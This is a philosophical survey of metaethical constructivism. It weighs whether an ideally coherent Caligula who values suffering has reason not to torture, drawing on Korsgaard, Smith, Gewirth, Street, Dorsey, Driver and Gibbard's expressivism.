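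Korsgaard also argues that Caligula has to be honest with himself. He cannot simply decide to believe whatever would cause the most suffering, because he would first have to find out which belief really would. According to Chappell, who neither endorses nor rejects the argument, Korsgaard extends this to honesty with other people by saying that there is no reason to treat oneself differently. But Caligula has an obvious reason to do so, since accurate beliefs help him torture his victims and might help his victims escape.

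### Can a bad agent be an agent?

The more closely Korsgaard ties agency to morality, the harder it is for her to explain how anyone acts badly. If Caligula is not an agent at all, the harm he does to his victims is more like storm damage than a crime. She answers that agency comes in degrees, so a bad agent is a defective agent but still an agent, just as a shabby house is still a house.

Pauer-Studer (2017) objects in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that people often pursue evil ends with careful reflection and planning, and may be thoroughly unified in doing so. She also finds a conflict in Korsgaard's theory. To justify morality, Korsgaard argues that an autonomous will must follow the categorical imperative, which the Formula of Universal Law expresses. But to explain wrongdoing, she says that bad people have chosen the wrong law, which means that an autonomous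 will can follow a different law. Rose-Barry (2017) likewise concludes in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* that Korsgaard cannot account for evil people, and that anyone who bases agency on self-constitution must give up the parts of the theory that Korsgaard takes from Plato and Kant.

Pauer-Studer's own solution is to treat the categorical imperative as constitutive of the practice of morality rather than of agency as such. Someone who rejects it outright loses his identity as a moral agent, much as someone who rejects the rules of basketball stops being a basketball player. She thinks we all have a reason to take part in morality, because otherwise we would be at the mercy of other people's wills. But the self-serving Caligula is already safe from other people's wills, and the impartial one does not mind being at their mercy if that leads to more suffering. Both would lose their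 moral identity but would still be agents.

Chappell offers Korsgaard some empirical support, suggesting that people who think the wicked are often highly effective tend to have fictional characters in mind, such as Richard III or Vito Corleone. Hitler, by contrast, stayed in bed until ten and spent his mornings ranting at his generals, and Himmler devoted much of his time to designing uniforms. Chappell concedes in a footnote, after a query from Parfit, that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. But effective villains could be rare and still be possible.

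### Smith's ideal agent

Smith's argument starts from a Humean theory of action, on which people act from a belief and a desire. This makes it attractive as a reply to Caligula's defenders, because Humeans usually hold that reason cannot criticise what a person wants for its own sake. In *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, Davis (2016) sets out the derivation roughly as follows.

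1. To understand some concepts is to know what makes their instances good. "Toaster", "burglar" and "tennis player" are examples, and so is "agent". A good agent is very capable of knowing the world and of realising his final desires, the things he wants for their own sake. An ideal agent has and exercises both capacities fully, across a wide range of circumstances.
2. The two capacities can conflict. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to believe that his son is innocent. To satisfy this desire whatever happens, he would have to keep the belief even if the evidence went against it.
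3. A stronger desire not to interfere with his own reasoning would resolve the conflict. It would make his mind more coherent, so an ideal agent has it.
4. The same conflict could arise tomorrow. So an ideal agent also wants not to interfere with his future reasoning, and wants to make sure that he will still be able to reason.
5. He relies on other people not to interfere with him, just as he relies on his future self. It would be arbitrary to extend his concern to himself and not to them. So he wants to help all agents have rational capacities and not to interfere when they use them.
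6. People have reason to do what their ideal selves would want. So everyone has reason to help and not to interfere.

Torture would violate this requirement, because a person in agony can hardly think or pursue her own aims. But the conclusion applies to rational capacities, not well-being, so it would not obviously give anyone a reason not to torture a dog.

Caligula has no wish to believe anything false, so he does not have the conflict in step 2. Smith can reply that an ideal agent must be able to reason well even in circumstances where he would have such a wish. But this reply supports only a concern for Caligula's own mind. His victim's mind creates no similar conflict, since he can know everything about the world and still satisfy his desire to torture her. A desire not to interfere with her would introduce a conflict, because he would then want both to torture her and to leave her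 alone. If ideal agents acquire new desires because these make them more coherent, coherence seems to count against Caligula acquiring this one.

Step 5 therefore has to rest on the charge of arbitrariness. Davis defends this charge by comparing agents who care only about the rational capacities of people nearby with agents who care about everyone's. Anyone's ability to reason might one day depend on a stranger, so agents who care about everyone's capacities possess their own more securely. But each of them is secure because the *others* care. Someone who lives among considerate people is safe whether or not he is considerate himself. Caligula can want everyone else to have Smith's desires without having them himself, and his distinction between his own capacities and other people's is not arbitrary, since he acts only with his own.

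Smith also argues that a person's reasons to keep his rational capacities working would remain even if he changed so much that he became someone else. If so, the person's concern was never just for himself. The impartial Caligula would agree, because he would gladly protect the mind of a successor who continued his torture. But this gives him a reason to care about other torturers, not about their victims.

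### Gewirth and the claim to a right

Gewirth tries to derive duties to other people from what everyone needs in order to act, including life, health, food, shelter, freedom, accurate information and enough peace of mind to act on their wishes. Beyleveld's *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* reconstructs the argument from a single agent's point of view. The argument applies to Caligula as follows.

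1. Caligula acts for a purpose and cares enough about it to pursue it.
2. He must take the necessary means to his purposes or give them up. If he denied this, he would not understand what it is to pursue a purpose.
3. Whatever his purposes are, he needs the general conditions of action. So he ought to defend them, unless he is willing to be less able to act.
4. He cannot keep them if other people take them away. So he must hold that others ought not to take them away against his will, which is to claim a right to them.
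5. He must claim this right simply because he is an agent. If he based it on being emperor, he would imply that he would have no such right if he lost his throne, yet he would still be an agent and would still have to claim it.
6. His victims are agents too, so he must grant them the same right.

If the argument works, both versions of Caligula contradict themselves whenever they torture someone. The impartial Caligula would let a better torturer take his place, but then the loss would not be against his will.

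Step 4 moves from "I need this" to "others have reason to let me have it." A chess player needs her queen and ought to defend it, but she does not think that her opponent ought to leave it alone. Williams makes the same point about a similar argument. An agent's need for freedom gives him a reason to resist anyone who threatens it, but his needs are not automatically reasons for anybody else. The agent may also decline to say anything about rights. Williams accepts the last step, since if being an agent is enough to give one person a right, it is enough for everyone.

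Beyleveld agrees that these objections are sound but denies that they apply to Gewirth. In his version, the argument relies on what an agent must accept to understand himself as an agent, not merely on what he wants or needs. This would explain why Caligula cannot avoid the commitment to defend his freedom, but not why that commitment concerns anyone else's reasons. If "others ought not to interfere" only means that interference would be bad for Caligula's purposes, he can grant that his cruelty is bad for his victims' purposes and carry on. If it means that other people have a reason to hold back, he has to grant his victims the same protection, but nothing in steps 1 to 3 requires him to make so strong a claim.

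A more recent argument against Street uses Gewirth's idea that some means are necessary for every end. If she denies that agents have reason to secure these means, she undermines the instrumental reasons her own theory relies on. If she accepts that they do, she admits that some reasons follow from agency itself. Since she defends Humean constructivism mainly by arguing that Kantian derivations fail, even one successful derivation would weaken her case.

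Street can take the second option with little damage to her objection, because a reason to stay alive and free is not a reason against torturing other people. A Kantian could add to the list of necessary means, for instance by arguing that nobody can act freely while subject to someone else's arbitrary will, and that only the rule of law prevents such subjection. But an emperor with a loyal guard can rule others arbitrarily without being subject to anyone's will himself, so this argument gives him no reason to care about their freedom.

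### Why be an agent?

Suppose one of these derivations succeeded, and cruelty did make Caligula a defective agent. David Enoch, a robust realist, asks why Caligula should care. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who resembles an agent as closely as possible but lacks whatever is supposed to be essential to agency. If told that he is not really acting, the shmagent can answer that he is happy with what he does instead. Smith's examples already suggest the problem, since a clumsy burglar falls short of the standards for burglars but may have no reason to improve.

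Defenders of constitutivism usually reply that nobody can opt out of agency the way a chess player can quit a game, because deciding to opt out is itself an action. Katsafanas points out in *Constitutivism* that people do escape agency temporarily when they sleep, but that they then do nothing intentional for ethics to judge. Velleman, who thinks that all action aims at self-understanding, adds that anyone who asks why he should have this aim is already trying to understand himself.

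Enoch replies that being unable to stop an activity does not give a person a reason to do it well. Someone forced to play chess might not care who wins and have no reason to try for checkmate. Katsafanas gives the similar example of religious ascetics, who may think they will never be rid of their desires for comfort and sex but fight them all the same. Perhaps Caligula could resent an unavoidable aim of agency in the same way. Luca Ferrero, who has defended constitutivism, concedes that the appeal to inescapability is "at best a defensive move" and does not explain where the authority of the norms comes from.

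Constructivists can answer Enoch's demand for a further reason to be an agent. He is asking for a reason that comes from outside every standpoint, and they deny that there are any. If the aim of agency really is part of Caligula's standpoint, Dependence implies that he has whatever reasons follow from it. But this answer works only if agency gives Caligula an aim he actually has, not just a standard by which other people can classify him as a poor specimen. The aim also has to conflict with cruelty, and the aims other constitutivists propose do not. Caligula understands what he is doing and why, so he satisfies Velleman's aim of self-understanding. Katsafanas thinks that action also aims at overcoming challenges, which Caligula could do by choosing victims who are hard to break.

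Hanson (2025) argues in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)* that the debate confuses two ways of escaping a norm. In what Hanson calls *jurisdictional* escapability, the norm no longer applies. A chess player who ought to move her queen but leaves the game to take a phone call breaks no rule of chess. In *normative* escapability, the norm still applies but may have no force of its own. A guest who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner breaks a rule of etiquette, but that may not matter.

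If Enoch's worry is that Caligula could escape morality's jurisdiction, showing that Caligula cannot stop being an agent would answer it. Hanson thinks Enoch is more concerned with whether the norms have any force, and that Enoch's chess example does not settle this. Even if the rules of chess give an uninterested player no reason to win, the norms of other activities might matter in their own right. She sees no obstacle to saying that some of these norms have force as a basic fact, which makes constitutivism compatible with robust realism.

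Hanson's reply would rescue constitutivism in a form that Kantian constructivists cannot accept. If the norms of agency matter as a basic fact, Caligula has a reason to follow them that does not come from his standpoint, and Dependence is false. Torturing people would then be wrong for him for much the same reason that a realist gives.

Some kind of inescapability may still explain why norms have force. In *Constitutivism's Plight*, Leffler tests four kinds against what he takes to be necessary features of that force. A forceful norm must not vary with people's desires, and people must be able to follow it, able to break it, and open to criticism if they do. Only a version of what Leffler calls "plight" inescapability meets all these conditions, and he argues that it leads to relativism. This is a serious problem for a Kantian, because Universality is a claim about every possible agent. If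 the norms of agency bind only some agents, they may not bind Caligula.

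## Street's Humean constructivism, which accepts the coherent villain

If nothing about being an agent gives Caligula a reason to stop torturing people, a constructivist can conclude that he has no such reason. Street accepts this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her describing Humean constructivism as "what we are forced to" once realism and Kantian constructivism have failed. Her main objection to realism is that it cannot explain how creatures shaped by evolution would have come to know independent truths about reasons. Humean constructivism also gives a positive account of where reasons come from.

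### How values produce reasons

For Street, to value something is to judge that one has reason to promote it. She thinks such judgments, unlike ordinary beliefs, motivate people by their nature. *Applications in Metaethics* uses the example of the traveller who has to get to Rome to reconstruct, in four steps, how she gets from these judgments to reasons.

1. The traveller judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, meaning a reason that settles what to do, and that flying is the only way. If she is fully aware of both judgments, she also judges that she has a reason to board a plane. Street considers this a conceptual truth.
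2. Suppose the traveller does not know that flying is the only way. By her own lights she still has a reason to board a plane, because in judging that she must get to Rome she commits herself to the means, whatever they are.
3. To have a reason by one's own lights is for the judgment that one has it to withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of one's other judgments about reasons.
4. According to constructivism, nothing more is needed for the reason to exist. So the traveller has a reason to board a plane.

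The second step explains how people can be wrong about their reasons. Ronnie, for example, would be wrong if he saw no reason to go to the party because he had not heard about the dancing.

### Beth's chili and Caligula's prisoner

Street illustrates a conflict between values with the example of Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. Beth doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. If both judgments gave her conclusive reasons, she would have conclusive reason to eat the chili and conclusive reason not to, which is a contradiction.

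Street resolves the conflict by asking which judgment is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds each one and how central it is to her web of judgments. Most of Beth's plans require her to be alive, but hardly anything depends on her eating this bowl of chili. So she has conclusive reason not to eat it, even though she is happily about to. A cook who had spent her life searching for the perfect chili, and would die for a mouthful of it, might have conclusive reason to eat.

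The same steps apply to Caligula's love of suffering as to Beth's wish for a long life. He judges that he has conclusive reason to make people suffer. Suppose that torturing a certain prisoner is the only way he can do so today. He has no other aim, so no deeper judgment conflicts with this one, and on this theory he has conclusive reason to torture the prisoner.

On Street's theory, a less well-informed Caligula could still make mistakes, but only about how to be cruel. For example, if he orders a whipping without knowing that the prisoner has lost all feeling in his back, he has no reason to order it.

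Actual cruel people often value other things too, and Street's theory gives more weight to the values they hold more deeply. A man may beat his son in fits of rage, and think during them that he is right to, although his life centres on the boy's happiness. On this theory, he has conclusive reason to stop. If cruelty were more central to his life than the boy, he might have conclusive reason to continue.

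### Does the theory rest only on what valuing is?

Street says she relies on no substantive views about what people should do, only on intuitions about what we can recognise as valuing. *Applications in Metaethics* disputes this by repeating the four steps for judgments about someone else's reasons. Suppose Caligula judges that the captain of his guard has conclusive reason to burn down a village, and the captain needs oil to do it. Caligula is then committed to judging that the captain has a reason to fetch oil, but it does not follow that the captain has one.

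So Caligula's judgments can commit him to a conclusion without making it true. To get from his commitments to his actual reasons, Street needs a further claim, Dependence, which says that each agent's own values determine what reasons he has. Dependence does not follow from the concept of valuing. A realist could agree with everything Street says about valuing, accept that Caligula is committed to judging that he has a reason to torture, and still deny that he has one.

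The rule about depth faces the same objection. Street says that the rule expresses no value of its own, because we are asking about this agent's reasons, and an agent is to be identified with her strongest and most central values. *Applications in Metaethics* answers that the claim that a person's identity settles her reasons is itself a substantive view about reasons.

A more precise version of the theory would not remove this difficulty. In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) give an account of what "ought" means that improves on Street's informal explanation. But they design it to respect the constructivist's core intuition that our practical commitments make normative claims true, so it cannot be independent evidence for that intuition. Street can still defend Dependence as part of the best overall theory of reasons, but her verdict on Caligula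 is then only as secure as her case against the rival theories.

### What follows from accepting Caligula

Most people, unlike Caligula, have reasons not to torture, because they care about others or about things that cruelty would destroy. Guardo reports that Street attributes this similarity in what people care about to a shared human nature, which could have been different. Darwin thought that if people had lived like hive bees, sisters might have considered it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Humean constructivism implies that they might have had good reason to do so.

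On Street's theory, other people can still have reason to stop Caligula. A guard who cares about the prisoner has a reason to free him and lock up Caligula, even if she learns that Caligula's values are perfectly coherent. The principle that one should leave coherent people alone is itself a claim about reasons, so it is true for the guard only if it follows from what she values. Hardly anyone values other people's coherence enough to let them torture. Similarly, an adviser who knows of a more painful method of torture has no reason to mention it, although Caligula would have a reason to use it.

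However, the guard can't say, as she may have wanted to, that Caligula is overlooking a reason to stop. Street doesn't find this kind of relativism alarming, and she argues that it should not weaken anyone's own commitment to morality.

### The comparison with love

Street points out that love is contingent too. A woman may know that if she had caught an earlier train, she would never have met her husband and would probably have loved someone else. She does not conclude that she has less reason to sit with him when he is ill. Street thinks that moral commitments can likewise be contingent and compelling.

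The American philosopher Michael Bratman objects that love's power to move people does not give it authority over what they should do. A jealous man may be unable to stop following his former wife, but this inability gives him no reason to follow her. So although love still moves people who know it is contingent, this does not show that contingent moral commitments have authority.

Street can answer that valuing is more than being driven. The wife takes her husband's illness to count in favour of staying with him, and her other values support this, whereas the jealous man may wish he could stop being jealous. On Street's theory, a commitment gets its authority from this kind of support. The distinction is reasonable, but it comes from the theory, so thinking about love will give little further help to someone who doubts the theory.

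Bratman also raises a problem about how love fits into a coherent standpoint. Love does not always respond to the pressures that shape a person's considered judgments. A father might conclude on reflection that he should give his daughter's needs no more weight than a stranger's, yet remain unable to see them that way. If his reflective judgments determine his reasons, those reasons may seem alien to him.

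The comparison with love is even weaker for judgments about other people. People who condemn cruelty think that strangers should refrain from it, whereas the wife does not think that strangers should love her husband. The comparison may reassure someone who worries that her own kindness is an accident of upbringing, but it gives her no grounds for saying that Caligula should be kind, because his passion for suffering is as contingent and compelling as the wife's love for her husband.

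### When values conflict

Philosophers often object that constructivism gives people too many reasons, such as Caligula's reason to torture, and too few, since someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child may not have one. Levy (2019), in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, adds that people with conflicting judgments may have no reasons for any of their options.

Levy imagines a café customer who judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup, while knowing that she cannot have both. Street holds that someone who contradicts herself this openly has not really made either judgment. On Street's view, then, neither judgment gives the customer a reason. But both dishes are tasty, filling and cheap, so she surely has some reason to choose each.

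Beth's conflict could be resolved because one of her judgments was deeper, but the customer holds both of hers equally weakly. Street might appeal instead to the customer's earlier judgment that she ought to have lunch. But Street's rule about means covers only necessary means, and neither dish is necessary because she could eat the other instead.

Extending the rule to any sufficient means would give the customer a reason for each dish. But killing yourself is a sufficient means of ending your hunger, so anyone who ought to relieve her hunger would also have a reason to kill herself. Some philosophers accept this and say it sounds false only because the reason is so weak. Levy thinks a constructivist cannot say this. Many people make the deep judgment that they have no reason whatever to kill themselves, and a theory that gives priority to deep judgments should not let such a weak reason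 override it.

Street could reply that having either the soup or the salad *is* necessary for having lunch, so the customer has a reason to have one or the other and should just pick. Real customers also have further values, such as a liking for hot food, that count in favour of particular dishes. Levy's customer has none, which makes her very unusual, but Levy denies that Street can dismiss a case for being merely possible. This seems fair, since Street's argument against Kantians relies heavily on the ideally coherent Caligula, who is also merely possible.

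None of this changes what the theory implies about Caligula, whose single aim protects him from such conflicts. But it weakens the case that the theory is the best account of reasons, which Street needs to justify accepting that implication.

### A believer like Caligula

Street denies that any moral conclusion follows from every standpoint, but she has claimed that constructivism itself does. She thinks her evolutionary argument gives everyone conclusive reason to accept constructivism, whatever they value. Otherwise, realists could say constructivism is false relative to their own standpoint and ignore it.

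Guardo argues that this contradicts another of Street's views, that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint. He describes Shannon, who usually follows the evidence but thinks she should not draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. Street argues, in part, that realists who see no connection between evolution and moral truth should conclude that most of their values are probably mistaken. That conclusion would make Shannon severely depressed, so by her standards she should not draw it, and Street's argument fails from her standpoint.

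Street might deny that Shannon is really a believer, but Guardo finds this no more convincing than Korsgaard's similar denial that a coherent Caligula is possible. If Street accepts an agent with no reason to be kind, she can hardly reject a believer with unusual standards of evidence. Guardo would give up the claim that constructivism follows from every standpoint. This would barely weaken Street's case against actual realists, because they share the standards of evidence that her argument uses.

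### Judgments about everyone

Bagnoli (2019) objects that Street's theory cannot make sense of ethical judgments that are meant to have authority over everyone. People who say that nobody may torture for fun mean to include Caligula. If they mean that he has a reason to stop, their claim is false on Street's theory.

Street can answer that people sometimes claim more than is true. Many people long assumed that "up" was the same direction everywhere. They were wrong, but the word remained useful because everyone in one place can agree on which way is up. Claims about reasons might similarly hold among people with ordinary human values. Street could also follow Foot and call Caligula's torture wrong while denying that he has a reason to stop. But Bagnoli wants a theory to explain the authority of such judgments over people like Caligula, and both answers give up that authority.

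Bagnoli also doubts that the two constructivisms are rival versions of one theory. She thinks Kantians set out to explain the authority of moral obligations, whereas Street analyses valuing and speaks only loosely of morality. Street would say that her theory covers all reasons, including moral ones. But if Bagnoli is right, a good analysis of valuing may still leave obligation unexplained.

Another critic, Mark LeBar, argues that Street cannot account for moral improvement. Suppose Caligula wakes up loving his subjects and keeps his new values for life. The change is terrible by his old values but good by his new ones. Street can call it an improvement from our standpoint, which is the one we judge from. But if a kind man became cruel, a nation of Caligulas could call that an improvement too, and Street would have to accept that this was equally true from their standpoint.

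### Reasons from a shared human nature

Some Humeans want a theory on which Caligula does have a reason to stop, but without Kant's view that reason alone provides it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposed one in 2018, drawing on Hume's account of taste. Hume thought that the agreement of experienced and unprejudiced critics shows which works of art are good, even if some people dislike them. Dorsey holds that humanity's shared evaluative nature determines what reasons people have. He treats agreement among people whose sentiments are "in a sound state" as evidence of what that nature favours. To be in that state, people need some acquaintance with what they are judging.

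On this view, Caligula can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about his reasons. Dorsey says such a person is socially dysfunctional and defeats himself, because he undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as socially productive beings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several problems for this proposal. It seems circular, because we need to know what human nature favours before we can say whose sentiments are sound. People's judgments might also fail to converge, or converge for irrelevant reasons such as a common superstition. The theory also rules out in advance the possibility that two different moralities are equally valid.

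Dorsey's repair also gives up Dependence, since the reason it gives Caligula comes from a nature he shares with other people rather than from his own standpoint. Caligula may ask why he should care about that nature, much as Humeans ask realists why anyone should care about facts independent of what they value. Even if Dorsey has an answer, it covers only human beings. A coherent torturer who belonged to a species whose nature favoured cruelty would have no reason to stop, so Universality would still be false.

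### Reasons from social life

Julia Driver, an American philosopher, tries to derive some reasons from the standpoint of social creatures who evaluate things. She suggests in a 2017 paper that it may be psychologically necessary for such creatures to treat another's well-being as at least some reason to act. When they discuss morality, they also have "a strong interest in being intelligible to each other", in words Bagnoli quotes. If everyone called people good or bad according to private likes and dislikes, they could not criticise one another usefully. So they correct their first reactions by taking a more general point of view, as Hume thought people do when they praise someone whose virtues bring them no benefit.

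This is a plausible account of why most people's values become more impartial as they learn to live together. It also allows for moral failure, since someone's first reactions may differ from what the general point of view supports. Whether it applies to Caligula depends on what makes someone a social creature. If being social requires sympathy, or a commitment to other people's well-being, he is not a social creature, and Driver's reasons do not apply to him. If it requires only living among people and communicating with them, he is one, but he can do both without sympathy, as when he gives his guards orders that they understand.

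Caligula could even use the general point of view. To frighten a city, he needs to know how people in general will judge his actions, and he can work this out without letting their judgment guide him. Bagnoli objects that theories of this kind recognise the universal aspiration of ethical judgments but do not fully justify it. Driver may explain why nearly all of us feel bound by norms of sympathy, but Caligula would still need a reason to be bound by them.

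### Attachment and loss

Street herself later looked for a route from agency to ethics. In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016), she asks whether every agent faces some problem that ethics is best placed to solve. She discusses Korsgaard's attempt to find one and then suggests her own, the problem of attachment and loss. To value anything is to become attached to something one can lose, as a parent can lose a child or a scholar her memory. The form of the problem depends on what the agent values, but Street explores the idea that every agent necessarily has it.

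Her proposed solution draws on Buddhism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes a standpoint of pure awareness, in which a person stops identifying with their particular life and identifies only with being the one who is aware. This standpoint is universal, and a person who takes it has nothing to lose. Street associates it with an ethics of compassion that does not use concepts such as right, wrong and obligation.

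If this worked, Caligula's own attachments would give him a reason to take up an ethical standpoint. Street could then keep Dependence and accept something close to Universality, but she would have to reject Possibility, because a fully informed and coherent agent's standpoint would yield a reason for compassion.

The self-serving Caligula does have the problem, since he could lose his throne, his health or his supply of victims, and he would hate it. But a person who has a problem can reasonably refuse a particular solution. A mother might rather risk unbearable grief than stop identifying with the life in which she loves her son. Caligula may feel the same about cruelty, and prefer to protect himself against loss in other ways, such as hiring more guards.

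The impartial Caligula is attached to suffering, so he suffers a loss whenever a prisoner recovers or a doctor discovers an anaesthetic. But he values all suffering, including his own distress. Relief from that distress would matter to him only if it made him a better torturer, and pure awareness might well make him a worse one if it led him to compassion.

Even an agent who took up this standpoint might not become compassionate. Someone who no longer identifies with any particular life might care equally about everyone's suffering, or be equally indifferent to all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that such an impersonal standpoint is hard to combine with the first-person one from which people decide what to do, and might alienate them from their own lives.

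Street's 2016 work therefore qualifies her acceptance of Caligula only slightly. She calls her remarks about a universal solution speculative and says only that one is possible. Her earlier verdict still holds unless someone shows that compassion solves a problem Caligula has from his own point of view. But she now treats whether it does as an open question, and a Humean who agrees with her can no longer say that the failure of Korsgaard's arguments settles the question.

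## What it means to disagree with a coherent villain

Caligula tells the guard that he ought to torture the prisoner, and she tells him that he ought not to. He points out that nothing he values counts against it. She replies that she knows this, but that he still ought not to do it. They seem to be disagreeing.

On Street's theory, Caligula and the guard disagree about what he ought to do, and the guard is wrong because Caligula's own values settle the question. A constructivist who dislikes this result could say instead that a claim's truth depends on the speaker's values, so that each of them says something true. The guard would then no longer be wrong, but it would be hard to see how the two contradict each other. Similarly, if he says "I am hungry" and she says "I am not", they can both be right because they are talking about different people.

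### Whether both can be right

Barros, who accepts Street's verdict on Caligula, considers several accounts of such exchanges. One, *indexical contextualism*, treats "wrong" like "today". If one person says "Today is sunny" and another says "Today is not sunny" a year later, they do not contradict each other. Likewise, "Torture is wrong" would mean that torture is wrong by the speaker's standards. The philosopher Paul Boghossian objects that this turns a moral claim into a description. Caligula could agree that torture is wrong by the guard's standards and carry on torturing.

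Barros prefers *non-indexical contextualism*, on which Caligula asserts exactly what the guard denies, but each speaker's standards determine whether that speaker's claim is true. Suppose John was a firefighter from 1990 to 2000. On one view of tense, "John is a firefighter" expresses the same claim in 1995 and in 2005, but it is true only in 1995. Similarly, what Caligula asserts can be true by his standards and false by the guard's. They disagree because she could not accept what he thinks without changing her mind, yet neither is mistaken by their own standards. Philosophers call this *faultless disagreement*.

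Boghossian argues that the idea is incoherent. The guard thinks that torture is wrong, so she has to think it false that torture is not wrong. She then has to think that anyone who believes it is not wrong, as Caligula does, is mistaken. Barros suggests in reply that she can call Caligula's claim both false and *accurate*, meaning true by the standards of the person who makes it.

This answer is consistent, but the guard probably wanted to do more than reject a claim she admits is accurate. Barros thinks she also wants to change Caligula's behaviour, because it obstructs what she values. If so, we would expect people to care less about wrongdoers who are far away. Some experiments fit this prediction. Participants judged moral disagreements between other people, and in one study they were more willing to say that neither side had to be incorrect when the two came from distant cultures. But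 as Barros notes, the participants were outside observers, and a large minority still thought one side had to be wrong. People also condemn the real Caligula, who died almost two thousand years ago and no longer obstructs anyone's aims.

A more serious difficulty is that this semantics does not fit Humean constructivism as well as Barros thinks. Barros pairs them because both appeal to a person's own standpoint, but the semantics uses the speaker's standpoint, while constructivism uses that of the person whose reasons are in question. These are the same person when Caligula talks about himself. When the guard says that Caligula has a reason to stop, her values make the claim true according to the semantics, but Dependence makes it false. Barros could apply the semantics only to words like "wrong" and keep Street's account of "reason". The guard could then faultlessly call the torture wrong,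 but she would still be mistaken in telling Caligula that he has a reason to stop.

### The question of what to do

On Schwartz and Velasco's account, a constructivist who says what someone ought to do is reporting what that person's attitudes entail and takes no stand on the act itself. A chess player can say in this sense that her opponent ought to move his rook, while hoping that he won't spot the move. Likewise, the guard could free the prisoner while saying that Caligula ought to torture him. This sense of "ought" is useful, but the guard was using a different one when she argued with Caligula.

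Suppose a nation of Caligulas uses the word "good" for whatever causes suffering. When they call torture good and we deny it, we may both be speaking truly, because the word refers to a different property in each language. Street has used a similar case against some realists. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), the philosopher Timothy Williamson replies by asking why both groups could not be expressing truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Even if they are, a traveller who knew both languages and all these truths would still have to decide whether to torture anyone.

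Gibbard thinks we use normative words to settle such questions. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he argues that to say what someone ought to do is to express a plan for what to do in that person's position. A historian who says that Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon is expressing a plan to turn back if she were Caesar at the river, not reporting what Caesar's ambitions supported. She can have this plan even though she will never need it, and it can conflict with other plans.

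The position the guard plans for includes the person's values. A man who has never gambled may decide that he should stay out of casinos even if he comes to care only about roulette, and so has values that favour going in. In the same way, the guard can plan for being Caligula, who loves suffering and has no competing values, and her plan is not to torture. She is therefore coherent when she says that he ought not to torture, even given his values.

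Gibbard used the example of the coherent woman with anorexia to make this point in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, where he wrote of norms rather than plans. In that book, to call an act irrational is to express one's acceptance of norms that rule it out. If "irrational" simply meant "inconsistent or ill-informed", it would be contradictory to say that the woman is consistent and well informed but that it is irrational for her to starve herself to death for the sake of her figure. Yet people can say this and understand each other, whether or not they are right. Those who say it accept norms against starving oneself for such a reason, and these norms apply even to someone who accepts different ones.

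The Caligula case extends the point from self-destruction to cruelty. Gibbard can accept that Caligula is consistent without concluding that Caligula may do as he likes, because whether Caligula is consistent and what to do if one is Caligula are separate questions.

### Disagreement in plan

If the guard plans to have fish for dinner and Caligula plans to have meat, they do not disagree, because each is planning only for their own dinner. They do disagree about torture, because they have incompatible plans for what to do if one is Caligula. They also disagree about what to do in the guard's situation, since Caligula's plan for being her is to lock the cell and fetch the whip.

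Gibbard compares disagreeing with another person's decision to changing one's mind. A woman who decided yesterday to resign and decides today to stay has rejected her earlier decision, not merely come to feel differently. Gibbard thinks people treat one another's decisions the same way because doing so helps them work out together how to live. This is a good reason to treat a friend's plans as something to accept or reject, but a weaker one in Caligula's case, since nobody expects to learn much from him about how to live. Still, the guard may need to discuss Caligula with the other guards, and they can hardly do that without taking a view on his decisions.

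Plans also have to work in arguments the way beliefs do. The guard might accept that Caligula ought not to torture the prisoner, and that if he ought not to, she ought not to fetch the key. She could then conclude that she ought not to fetch it. In the "if" clause she expresses no plan against torture, so the expressivist has to explain why the argument is valid. This is the Frege–Geach problem. Gibbard's solution, as Schroeter and Schroeter explain in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, relies on consistency in planning. Someone who decides to court a woman commits himself to intending nothing inconsistent with courting her. Likewise, if the guard accepted both premises and planned to fetch the key anyway, no complete plan for living would be consistent with both the premises and her plan.

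A plan for what to do if one is Caligula may still not oppose what Caligula does. Ayars (2021), in *Deciding for Others*, proposes a more direct expressivism, on which judging that someone should do something is deciding that he do it. The guard's judgment would then be a decision that Caligula stop, which would conflict with Caligula's own decision about the same act. But people often judge that someone should do what they hope he won't. A bidder at an auction, for example, may think that her rival should raise his bid while hoping that he stays silent. Gibbard can say that she plans to raise the bid if she is in her rival's position. On Ayars's theory, she has decided that he raise it, which fits badly with her hope.

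On Gibbard's account, claims about reasons express plans, so to accept Dependence is to plan, for every position one might be in, to give weight only to what one's values in that position would support. The guard instead plans to count a victim's pain against torture whatever her values would be, and she expresses this plan when she says that everyone, including Caligula, has a reason not to torture for fun. She therefore accepts Possibility and Universality and rejects Dependence. A realist accepts and rejects the same claims but appeals to independent facts to explain why, whereas Gibbard needs only the guard's plans to explain what she means.

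### Street's argument against the expressivist

Blackburn calls this kind of project *quasi-realism*. The quasi-realist starts with attitudes and tries to earn the right to say what realists say, such as that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. In a 2011 paper, Street argued that anyone who says this inherits the realist's difficulties, however they interpret the words. Blackburn sets out her argument and replies to it in *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*.

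1. Ben thinks that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if everyone thought it was fine. Ann thinks it would be fine even if everyone thought it was wrong. They have different standards, but they agree that some normative truths are independent of what people think.
2. A quasi-realist agrees with them, so she too accepts that there are independent normative truths.
3. Evolution has influenced what people value. Either it tended to push them towards those truths, or it pushed them away or in some unrelated direction.
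4. Evolution favoured values that helped people to survive and have children, and it would have done so whether or not those values were correct. So without some further explanation, we should conclude that we are probably hopeless at recognising independent normative truths.

If Caligula's values are coherent but mistaken, the guard has to ask how she knows that hers are not mistaken too. Making her values more coherent would not help her answer, since badly mistaken values can be perfectly coherent.

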